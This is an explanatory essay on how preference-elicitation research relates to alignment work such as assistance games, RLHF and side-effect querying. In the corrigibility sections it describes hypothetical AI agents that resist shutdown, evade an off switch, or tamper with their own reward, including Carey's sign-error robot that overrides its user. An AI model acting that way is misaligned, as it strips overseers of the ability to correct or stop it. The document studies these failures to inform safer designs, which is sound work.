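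Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discussed inverse reinforcement learning, optimal teaching and the economics of principals and agents. They also described a model by Fern and colleagues in which an assistant infers a person's hidden goal, and explained that it treats the person as part of the environment. The elicitation model does the same, but none of their 26 references is about preference elicitation. They cited one paper by Boutilier, a 1999 paper on coordination, because two players may have several equally good pairs of policies to choose from.

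None of the four reviews published by NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, mentions preference elicitation, and one calls the discussion of prior work "very comprehensive". The reviewers complained about the proofs, the lack of motivating examples and the absence of an experiment with real data.

### The best shortlist is also the best question

Boutilier's group had meanwhile moved on to questions that are easier to answer than standard gambles. In a choice query, the program shows a few options and the user picks her favourite. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, summarised two earlier papers on which options to show. The program can treat a set of options S as a shortlist from which the user takes something, or as a question whose answer improves the next recommendation. The two values are:

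Value as a shortlist = Σ P(x chosen) × (EU of x, given that choice)
Value as a question = Σ P(x chosen) × (best EU of any option, given that choice)

For example, a car-rental customer is equally likely to need space or easy parking:

| | Needs space | Needs easy parking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Small car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estate car | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Hatchback | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

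The estate car and the hatchback have the highest averages, but they make a poor shortlist because either customer would get a car worth only 0.7 to her. A shortlist of the van and the small car would give her one worth 1. The two pairs are equally good as questions, since her choice from either pair reveals what she needs and the program can then recommend the ideal car. The van and the small car are therefore the best shortlist and also one of the best questions.

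Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the best shortlist is always a best question too, if the user answers without mistakes. They took any set of options used as a question and replaced each option with the one the program would recommend if the user chose it. In the example, the van replaces the estate car and the small car replaces the hatchback. If the user chose the replacement for her original answer, the new set would give her exactly the value of the original question. She can choose whichever new option she likes best, so she gets at least that much. No question can therefore be worth more than the best shortlist. When the program uses that shortlist as a question, it is worth at least as much, because the program can always recommend what the user chose, so no other question is worth more.

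The same result holds for minimax regret. The regret of a shortlist is the most a user could lose by having to choose from it instead of from all the options. The shortlist with the smallest regret, when used as a question, also leaves the smallest regret after the less helpful answer.

A program can therefore recommend and ask at the same time, and the user can stop whenever she sees something she likes. The result also saves computation, because a shortlist is easier to evaluate than a question. Repeating the replacement step until nothing changes is faster still, although it may stop at a set that isn't the best. These were the times for the version with probabilities:

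| Number of options | Exact search over questions | Exact search over shortlists | Repeated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 1,815 seconds | 405 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 506 | 2 weeks | 2 days | 0.05 seconds |

In most simulations, the program found the best product after only a few questions. If users err more often when two options are close in utility, the theorem guarantees only that the best shortlist is a nearly optimal question, but Viappiani and Boutilier found the difference surprisingly small in practice. The regret version does not directly allow for mistaken answers. Both versions are myopic, so they can miss questions that help only in combination.

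### From products to robot behaviour

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, carried the idea over to reinforcement learning. They wanted to train swarms of robots, for which an expert can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the right behaviour but can still judge what she sees. The robot repeatedly demonstrates a new policy, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. Akrour and colleagues cited Viappiani and Boutilier's 2010 paper and took their criterion from it. A new demonstration x is worth the average, over all utility functions that fit the expert's answers, of:

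the larger of u(x) and u(best demonstration so far)

This is the value of a two-option shortlist with one option already fixed. Fixing an option can reduce the value. In the rental example, if the customer has already seen the estate car, the best second option is the small car, and the pair is worth 0.85 instead of 1.

Akrour and colleagues also had to approximate the average. The program searched over the settings of a neural network, 37 in one test and 397 in the other, and judged behaviour by the share of time the robot spent in each type of situation. It could not average over every utility function in so large a space, so it used one representative function for each possible answer and a rough estimate of how likely that answer was. They tested the approximation on artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, where it worked well but gradually got worse as the number of dimensions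 grew. They acknowledged that the approximation "lacks the approximate optimality guarantees" of the original.

Akrour and colleagues then tried the method on two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. A simulated expert gave the rankings. The method matched inverse reinforcement learning on both problems after about 15 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only seven rounds for the car and two for the patient, but it started with an expert's demonstration. Akrour's program received only a yes-or-no judgement for each attempt.

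### Learning from human comparisons

The best-known descendant of this work is the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watches two video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network learns a reward function from these comparisons while a second network learns a policy that maximises the predicted reward. If r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model assumes that:

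P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

It also assumes that 10 percent of answers are random. Viappiani and Boutilier had used the same formula to model customers who make mistakes, but both groups took it from older work in statistics and psychology, so the overlap isn't evidence that the later group borrowed it from them.

Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's, and that their way of collecting feedback closely followed a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. They chose questions differently, though, by training three reward predictors on different samples of the answers and asking about the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They wrote that the program would ideally use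 the expected value of information, citing Akrour and colleagues, but left that to future work. Viappiani and Boutilier's criterion therefore entered the 2017 paper only as a goal, and only through its citation of Akrour and colleagues, who had cited them.

The question that predictors disagree about most may not be the one with the highest value of information. Suppose the three predictors give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that one way of falling over is better than another, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 that one promising way of walking is better than another. The program would ask about the falls because the predictors disagree more about them, even though it is already clear that the robot should do neither. The answer might improve predictions elsewhere, but the question about walking bears directly on what the robot should do. Systems that gave product advice had the same fault when they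 chose questions by entropy.

The method also dropped the stopping rules of the Stanford and Toronto programs, which decided when to stop asking questions based on how much the user might still lose. Christiano and colleagues collected a planned number of comparisons, such as 700 for a simulated robot and 5,500 for an Atari game, and requested them less often as training went on. Because the program averaged three predictors into one reward function, it had no probability distribution from which to calculate the value of another answer.

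In exchange, the method worked on much harder tasks and with real people. Akrour's program could assume that utility was a weighted sum of a few measurements, while the neural network learned rewards directly from the observations. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and 700 of their answers were enough for the simulated robots to perform nearly as well as with the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips in less than an hour from 900 comparisons made by the researchers. Five thousand comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so a wasted question mattered much less than in an interview with a patient.

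Christiano and colleagues described their method as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a later survey (2019), contrasts choosing questions by disagreement with choosing them by expected information. It calls the second problem "closely related to preference elicitation", citing a 2018 paper by Zintgraf and colleagues.

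### Questions about side effects

The Toronto work more directly influenced research on an AI safety problem that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016. A robot that pursues a goal may change things its user cares about but never mentioned, for example by tracking dirt over a carpet. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, a 2018 paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh at Michigan, used minimax regret to decide what the robot should ask about.

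The robot knows its task and its reward, but not which features of the house it may change. It treats every uncertain feature as forbidden until the user permits the change. It may ask her once about at most k features, and she says whether each may change. The robot then follows the best policy that changes only permitted features.

Suppose a robot can reach a switch in 10 minutes without side effects, or in 2 minutes across the carpet. Opening a door shortens the safe trip to 8 minutes, and opening the door and moving a box shortens it to 5. The regret of a question is how many minutes the robot could have saved by asking a different question of the same size. The table shows the worst case for each question.

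| Question | What the user would permit in the worst case | Time after this question | Time after the best rival question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Door only | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Door | Carpet only | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Box | Carpet only | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Carpet and door | Door and box | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | Door and box | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Door and box | Carpet only | 10 | 2 | 8 |

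The robot should ask about the carpet if it can ask about only one feature, and about both the carpet and the door if it can ask about two. The minimax regret rises from 2 to 3 because the question used for comparison may now cover two features as well. The longer question is still better for the robot because it cuts the worst-case delay, compared with the fastest route the user would have permitted, from 5 minutes to 3.

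In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, the imagined opponent chose a rival policy and a reward function. In Zhang and colleagues' method, it chooses a rival question and the set of features that the user would permit. They said their definition of regret was similar to the one in Regan and Boutilier's 2010 paper, and they used a close relative of that paper's nondominated policies. Their program first finds every policy that would be best under some combination of permissions. It starts with the best policy when everything is permitted, forbids the features that this policy changes, solves the problem again and repeats. The program doesn't need to ask the user about features that none of these policies change.

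In the paper's example, this ruled out one door and one box and left four relevant features. Those four features give 16 combinations of permissions, but the program could skip 11 of them because it had already found the best policy for each. But in the worst case, the number of policies it must compute doubles with each additional relevant feature.

The program then searches for the best question without evaluating all of them, because evaluating one can rule out many others. If a question about features A and B has high regret because of a policy that changes feature C, no question can have lower regret unless it covers more of the features that policy changes.

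Zhang and colleagues tested the program in 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. Every layout had a safe route along the edge. Carpeted cells had zero cost, and the other cells had random costs. The program found the same questions as an exhaustive search in much less time. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with a greedy heuristic from an earlier paper by Viappiani and Boutilier, which builds the question from one damaging policy at a time. The heuristic often found the best question when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but did worse than the program as that number increased. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions did well. The gap was largest for questions about four carpets when all ten were relevant.

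The method assumes that the user answers correctly and that permission to change one feature implies nothing about another, so a user who lets the robot move one box must still answer separately for the next. Choosing a poor question can slow the robot but cannot make it unsafe, because it never changes a feature without permission.

This work was part of AI alignment research from the start. Singh (2017) presented it at a workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence, as *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, and part of the funding came through the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers a robot that starts with no safe policy. The robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that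 none exists.

### Minimax regret in training

Alignment research has since returned to minimax regret, with a different unknown. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. Their example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to that corner and ignore cheese elsewhere.

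Suppose that finding the cheese is worth 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in 200. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses 0.005 on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average is within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at this one. In a new set of mazes where the cheese is elsewhere 90 percent of the time, the mouse loses 0.9 on average.

Minimax regret instead scores the mouse by the maze where its regret is highest. A mouse that goes to the cheese in every maze has zero regret, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within 0.01 of that loses at most 0.01 in each maze, however common that maze later becomes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both results in general. They also showed that maximin can fail here. If the cheese is out of reach in some maze, every policy scores zero in its worst case, so maximin ranks a mouse that looks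 for cheese no higher than one that doesn't.

In practice, nobody can compute the regret of every policy in every maze, so existing training methods use a second program that repeatedly searches for mazes in which the agent's regret is high. In grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained on ordinary random mazes learned the wrong goal. Regret-based methods, especially the more advanced ones, were more robust but sometimes failed too.

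The Toronto programs were given a model of the environment but not the exact reward, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues treated the reward as known and studied uncertainty about which environments the agent will meet. They assumed that the reward is correct even in the rare mazes, but acknowledged that designers may specify it wrongly in such cases. They suggested that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain there, which is close to the problem Regan and Boutilier had studied. But their discussion of related work doesn't mention the Toronto papers. They credited the minimax regret objective to Savage and the training method to a 2020 paper by Dennis and colleagues.

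### Assistance games at a larger scale

Most research on assistance games after 2016 considered only a few possible reward functions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduces a game in which a person and an assistant build a structure together in Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Boutilier's 2002 model already allowed infinitely many utility functions, but its program made a single decision after its last question, whereas the Minecraft assistant has to infer the plan while it is building.

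The algorithm produced better assistants than a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On structures absent from training, the assistant completed about 27 percent of the goal, and the simulated person took about 158 actions. In this test, the simulated person was a fixed model that imitated human players, so it could not adapt its behaviour to teach the assistant. Its behaviour was part of the environment, as the user's answers had been in 2002.

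### Who cited the earlier work

For three of these papers, the table counts the references with Chajewska, Boutilier or Regan as an author. Two of the papers, by Hadfield-Menell et al. and Christiano et al., each introduced one of the main approaches to learning what people want. The third, by Zhang et al., applied minimax regret to a safety problem.

| | All references | By Chajewska, Boutilier or Regan | On eliciting preferences or rewards |
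|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Christiano and colleagues | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 22 | 4 | 3 |

Only one of the three papers cites the earlier work on elicitation, and none cites Chajewska. Three papers are too few to estimate how often alignment researchers cited this work, and the paper by Zhang and colleagues was included because it used a Toronto method. A missing citation also doesn't prove that the researchers were unaware of the field. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged "a large literature on preference elicitation" in their conclusion, and claimed only to be the first to show that such techniques could scale economically to the most advanced reinforcement learning systems.

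## Why alignment writing seldom built on the earlier work

Alignment researchers could have taken much more from preference elicitation than they did. They may have been working on a different problem, or have found the old methods too limited or the old model of the user too simple. They may also have belonged to a community that didn't read the elicitation papers, or have had an easier method available. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Craig Boutilier have made remarks relevant to some of these explanations. The rest is inference from the papers' aims and citations.

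### Correction instead of advice

The Stanford program and most of the Toronto programs gave advice. A patient who disliked a recommendation could ignore it, and the program could not stop her. Alignment writers were concerned with machines that act on their own and might prevent people from correcting them. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes its definition of the term from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who noted that rational agents by default have an incentive to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences.

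*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used uncertainty about utility to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that has utility u to the person. She knows u, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

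Suppose the robot believes that u is 4 with probability 0.75 and −6 with probability 0.25. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when u is 4 and switches the robot off when u is −6. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3, so the robot gains 1.5 by leaving its off switch alone.

A robot that was certain u was 4 would gain nothing by waiting for the person's decision, and it would lose if she sometimes made mistakes. If she were wrong 10 percent of the time, waiting would be worth only 3.6, so this robot would act without waiting for her. The uncertain robot would still wait, because waiting would be worth 2.55 and acting at once would be worth 1.5. It would stop waiting only if she were wrong more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of an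 autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

The paper's 13 references fit the idea that its writers had a different problem in mind. They include work on self-preservation in machines, on interrupting a learning program, and on the economics of wages and contracts, but nothing by Boutilier, Chajewska or Koller. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise discusses uncertainty about rewards as one of three ways to counter a machine's resistance to shutdown, along with making the machine indifferent to shutdown and having it behave as if shutdown will never happen. The early elicitation programs needed none of these methods because they could not resist their users.

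However, the off-switch game uses the same mathematics as deciding whether to ask a question. The gain of 1.5 from waiting is the value of information of the bound query "Is u at least 0?" The query splits at 0, the utility at which acting and switching off are equally good, and Chajewska, Koller and Parr had already proved that the best question splits at such a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative expected value, but they did not connect it with elicitation.

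"The Off-Switch Game" explained why AI researchers usually ignore uncertainty about rewards. A planner that cannot learn more about the reward function can replace the distribution with its mean without changing its behavior. An off switch lets the planner learn more, because the person's decision to press it gives the planner information about the reward. The Stanford program had already relied on both points in 2000.

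The result does not depend on game theory either. The main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues only needs a person who follows a fixed rule and switches the robot off whenever u is negative, although they stressed that the robot must not treat the person as a random event unrelated to u, like a lightning strike. The users in the elicitation programs followed rules of this kind. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem using a device that John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s, in which an imaginary player called Nature draws u from a known distribution at the start.

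The two problems differ when the robot has other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot might then disable its off switch, learn about u from another source, and decide for itself. An elicitation program also compares sources of information, but it gains nothing by disabling one to use another.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) moves further from elicitation. It considers an agent that can tamper with its own reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary one. Suppose the highest ordinary reward is 1, the constant is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. Without tampering, the agent can earn at most 10. With tampering, it earns 27 from the next step onwards. Shutdown earns 0, so the agent also has a reason to avoid it.

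The paper concludes that no single reward function can meet all the criteria for corrigibility across problems of this kind, and proposes several reward functions in a strict order of priority. The agent considers its task reward only after the safety rewards have ruled out unacceptable actions. This result applies to an agent that maximises the rewards it will receive. A program that judged tampering by its effect on the user's utility would count it as no gain. But the proposal gives up the single utility function that the Stanford and Toronto programs were designed to learn.

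### Methods that needed a short list of features

Another possible reason is scale. The exact methods for choosing policies worked only on small MDPs, and the methods for choosing products needed a designer to list the relevant features. Boutilier's car-rental program could search 61 billion combinations because they were built from 26 features, whose values the program could bound. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word replies, but a bigger obstacle than this number is that there is no agreed list of features that make a reply good.

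In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a similar limit for assistance games, which he called "first and foremost" an analytical tool. A direct implementation would presumably use Bayesian inference to track the machine's uncertainty about its objective, and he thought available inference methods were not good enough for a system powerful enough to pose a threat. He was speaking about his own framework, so applying his remark to the Stanford and Toronto programs is an inference. Even so, he said researchers should invest "very heavily" in estimating uncertainty about utilities.

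The elicitation researchers had begun to loosen the requirement for a fixed list themselves. Boutilier (2009), in *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, a set of lecture slides, considered a customer who wants a safe car but has her own definition of safety. One customer may mean airbags and crash ratings, while another means good brakes and tyres. The utility of a car x is then:

u(x) = r(x) + b × c(x)

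Here r(x) is the value of the car's catalogue features, c(x) is 1 if the car fits her definition and 0 otherwise, and b is the bonus for fitting it. The program asks questions such as "Do you consider this to be a safe car?" and calculates minimax regret over all the definitions consistent with her answers.

The program does not have to learn the customer's whole definition of safety. Suppose one car has catalogue features worth 0.8, another has features worth 0.5, and the bonus for being safe is 0.2. The second car is worth at most 0.7 even if it is safe, while the first is worth at least 0.8 even if it isn't. The program can therefore recommend the first car without asking what the customer means by safety. For qualities such as "cute", which can't be defined by catalogue features, Boutilier turned to collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's judgements from those of other people.

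Sampling and approximation, which the 2001 Stanford method and Akrour and colleagues used, also make larger problems feasible. Choosing questions by their effect on the decision therefore does not require a short list of outcomes.

Scale also cannot explain why papers on tiny problems did not build on the earlier work. The off-switch game has three actions and one unknown number, and the paperclip example adds only a few actions. Earlier methods had handled much larger problems, with 22 outcomes or 150 unknown values.

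### A user with fixed preferences

The early programs assumed that a user has a fixed utility function, understands the outcomes in the questions, and answers them honestly and mostly correctly. Alignment researchers might have ignored the programs because these assumptions are unrealistic. Boutilier himself raised much of this criticism in 2009. He wrote that standard questions do not help people explore or construct their preferences, and that the wording of the questions can bias the answers. Standard questions also restrict the conversation to a vocabulary the designer chose.

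He nevertheless had some encouraging evidence from real users. In a study with Braziunas, then under review, people found minimax regret understandable and fairly intuitive, although they accepted some types of question more readily than others. They reached nearly optimal decisions with much less time and effort than searching a small database took. This is better evidence than simulated customers can give, but choosing from a database is easier than stating preferences about unfamiliar medical outcomes or a robot's long-term behaviour.

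Errors in the user model become more serious when a machine acts on its conclusions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a variant of the assistance game. A robot can take a safe action, which is always worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and tells the robot what to do.

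In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. Even if she always gives the best order, her average result is:

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

The three terms cover the cases where θ is 0, where θ is 1 and the robot works properly, and where θ is 1 and the robot has the error. An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot is already sure that carrying on is better than stopping, and her order would not change that.

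Carey then considered a robot whose code forces it to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and, if the robot disobeys, order it to shut down. The person gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the off switch, the faulty version does so and the average becomes negative again. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the working version shut down too, so the person gets nothing.

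A more subtle method gives the robot, when it is switched off, exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch would reduce the robot's reward even slightly, but fails if avoiding it would increase the reward slightly, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else. Carey concluded that an off switch should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, so that it still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong.

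The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends on them. If fewer than about 6 percent of robots had the error, the average would be positive even without an off switch. The faulty robot is also completely certain about the sign. If it gave a 10 percent probability to the correct sign, it would treat an order to shut down as strong evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and it would obey. Complete certainty is also why the Stanford program could not recover from a mistaken answer.

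Carey would reply that the designer cannot list every possible error in advance. To rely on uncertainty alone, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and utility functions is intractable. He described a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person choose the good action many times and predicts each choice perfectly, because it sees only one possible action. After passing this test of its user model, it starts to act for itself and chooses the bad action every time.

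This failure resembles Boutilier's problem of a fixed vocabulary. If the program's description of an outcome leaves out something the user cares about, more questions in the same terms will not reveal it. When a car-rental program with this fault recommends a disappointing car, the customer can refuse it, but the person in Carey's example has no such protection.

Too much uncertainty can also make a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how useful a robot would be to customers whose preferences it could observe only imprecisely. It was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its average value to the customer, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes this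 as a trade-off between performance and confidence that shutdown will be possible, and suggests experiments on ways to improve corrigibility other than uncertainty about rewards.

These are good reasons to distrust a simple user model, but alignment researchers used similar models themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated as a key assumption that the person acts at least approximately according to a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a broader "preferentist" approach to alignment, which models human behaviour as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences and treats expected utility as the standard of rationality for AI systems. Researchers who accepted these assumptions in their own work are unlikely to have rejected elicitation because of them.

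### Separate research communities

Perhaps the alignment researchers came from a different part of AI. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he had worked on robot motion planning earlier in his doctorate, which Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell supervised. He began his account of the background to assistance games with MDPs and inverse reinforcement learning, and named inverse optimal control as a neighbouring field with much related work. All three start from behaviour or planning, so a researcher following them might not come across interviews with patients or car-rental customers.

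Boutilier's work moved towards commercial applications. In 2009 he called users' preferences a "bottleneck" in AI; his aim was to match people to suitable products, services and information. His Google Research profile lists advisory work for the company CombineNet from 2001 to 2010 and a start-up, Granata Decision Systems, which he co-founded in 2012. He moved to Google in 2015, the year before the assistance game paper appeared. His research there now includes recommender systems, preference elicitation and the use of large language models.

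Both fields saw recommender systems as an application, so a shortage of common applications does not explain the lack of exchange between them. Elicitation researchers had worked on recommendation for years. Hadfield-Menell suggested to Filan that assistance games could help a company such as Facebook specify what content it wants to recommend, because behavioural feedback measures this poorly.

At least one alignment researcher knew the preference elicitation literature. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) wrote that AI researchers had embraced uncertainty about the world since the 1980s but ignored uncertainty about the objective. He allowed for "some honorable exceptions" and, in an endnote, named researchers in preference elicitation as an obvious one. There he cited Boutilier's 2003 paper on expected expected utility and the model of an assistant by Fern and colleagues.

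Russell suspected that most AI researchers had accepted, without examining it, a standard model in which people have objectives and pursue them, so machines should do the same. This testimony from a participant explains why AI in general neglected uncertain objectives, but not why alignment researchers, who rejected the standard model, made so little use of work by people who had rejected it earlier. Russell's endnote came three years after the assistance game paper, so it does not establish what he or his co-authors had read by 2016.

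Another of Russell's endnotes suggests how alignment researchers could have managed without the elicitation papers. Uncertainty about preferences is formally equivalent to ordinary uncertainty about the world. Instead of treating a traveller's liking for the seaside as uncertain, a program can assume that she likes enjoyable places and treat it as uncertain whether the seaside is one. Russell traced this idea to Harsanyi in game theory and to Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility in decision theory. He mentioned it as a technical excuse for ignoring uncertain preferences, because it seems to move the uncertainty from the person into the world.

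The equivalence also makes it easy to rebuild the basic elicitation model from general tools. A researcher who knows POMDPs can make the utility function part of the hidden state, as Boutilier did in 2002. The assistance game paper did the same in 2016 and did not need Boutilier's work to do so. More specialised results, such as the dependence of averages on the unit of utility and rules for choosing among hundreds of possible questions, are harder to rediscover. Separate research communities are therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence for them consists of careers and reference lists. In these remarks, neither Russell nor Hadfield-Menell explained why alignment papers made so little use of elicitation.

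### One reward model was practical

The comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 took little effort to collect, which reduced the need to choose each question carefully. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk to alignment researchers, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described learning a reward model from preferences as something they all knew well. By then, the approach had become known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

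A reward model of this kind assigns a single number to each piece of behaviour. It usually has no explicit distribution over the rewards that different people might have, so a program cannot use it to calculate the value of asking a particular user what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell pointed out that people's comparisons may depend on things missing from the reward model's input. Someone comparing two summaries, for example, may be judging more than their quality. He proposed treating the learned reward as an average over this hidden context. Such an average can conceal a disagreement that an elicitation program would query.

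Suppose half of all readers want a short summary and half want a long one. Each reader gives her preferred length a utility of 1, a medium length 0.5 and the other length 0. Readers split evenly between any two lengths, so a single reward model trained on their comparisons gives all three the same reward. A program with a distribution over readers could calculate that any fixed length has an expected utility of 0.5 and that asking first would raise this to 1. Asking would add nothing if every reader were indifferent, but the reward model would give the same rewards in that case too, so they can't be used to determine whether asking is useful.

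Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer summary A to summary B by 0.1, the other 40 percent prefer B by 0.5, and nobody makes mistakes. The reward model assigns A the higher reward because A wins more comparisons. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. This calculation needs a common unit for the two groups. Their choices among summaries cannot supply one, as Boutilier had shown in 2003. The newer method still depends on a choice of unit, but makes that choice less visible.

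A single reward also gives a machine no incentive to wait for correction in the off-switch game. In practice, though, developers can collect more comparisons and retrain the system. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that people already adapt AI systems continually as their goals and the world change. He wanted to build this process into the mathematics of the system so that it would account for oversight, whereas RLHF leaves much of the process to the developers.

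The success of this method helps explain why later researchers did not return to explicit uncertainty, though this is an inference from resource demands and convenience. The method's success cannot explain the citations in the assistance game and off-switch papers, which came out before Christiano and colleagues' results.

### Which explanations fit

Two of the papers that used the elicitation work and two that largely did without it give a rough test of these explanations.

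| Work | Its main question | Size of the problem | Use of elicitation research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues | Which behaviour should the robot show next? | 37 or 397 network settings | Adapted a criterion for choosing questions |
| The off-switch game | Will the robot accept correction? | One unknown number | Cited nothing by Boutilier, Chajewska or Koller |
| Christiano and colleagues | Can people teach complex behaviour cheaply? | Neural networks that learn from observations | Named value of information as a goal |
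| Zhang and colleagues | Which side effects should the robot ask about? | Up to ten uncertain features | Adapted minimax regret and nondominated policies |

Of the possible explanations, the difference in problems fits best. Akrour and Zhang both had to choose which question to ask, and both adapted methods that the Toronto group had designed for that purpose. In the off-switch game the question was fixed, because the robot's only way to ask was to propose an action and wait. "The Off-Switch Game" examined whether the robot had an incentive to ask at all, and a basic result about the value of information was enough to answer that.

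A second likely cause is that alignment researchers and the earlier planning researchers worked in separate communities. A difference in purpose explains why the assistance game paper did not use Toronto's algorithms, but not why its discussion of earlier work left out such a similar model. The work of Zhang and colleagues suggests that alignment researchers could easily draw on the other community's work once they had a reason to look for it.

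Scale and the practicality of a single reward model explain the work of Christiano and colleagues better than they explain the work of 2016. Christiano and colleagues knew that elicitation offered a better way to choose questions, but their approximation was good enough for tasks that the older programs could not attempt. Scale did not stop Akrour and colleagues from adapting the same idea to hundreds of settings, so it was a better reason to approximate the earlier methods than to ignore them.

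Unrealistic assumptions about the user are the weakest explanation, because alignment research made them too. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user always answers correctly, and the off-switch theorem assumes that the user always makes the right decision. Alignment researchers criticised these assumptions mainly in one another's work.
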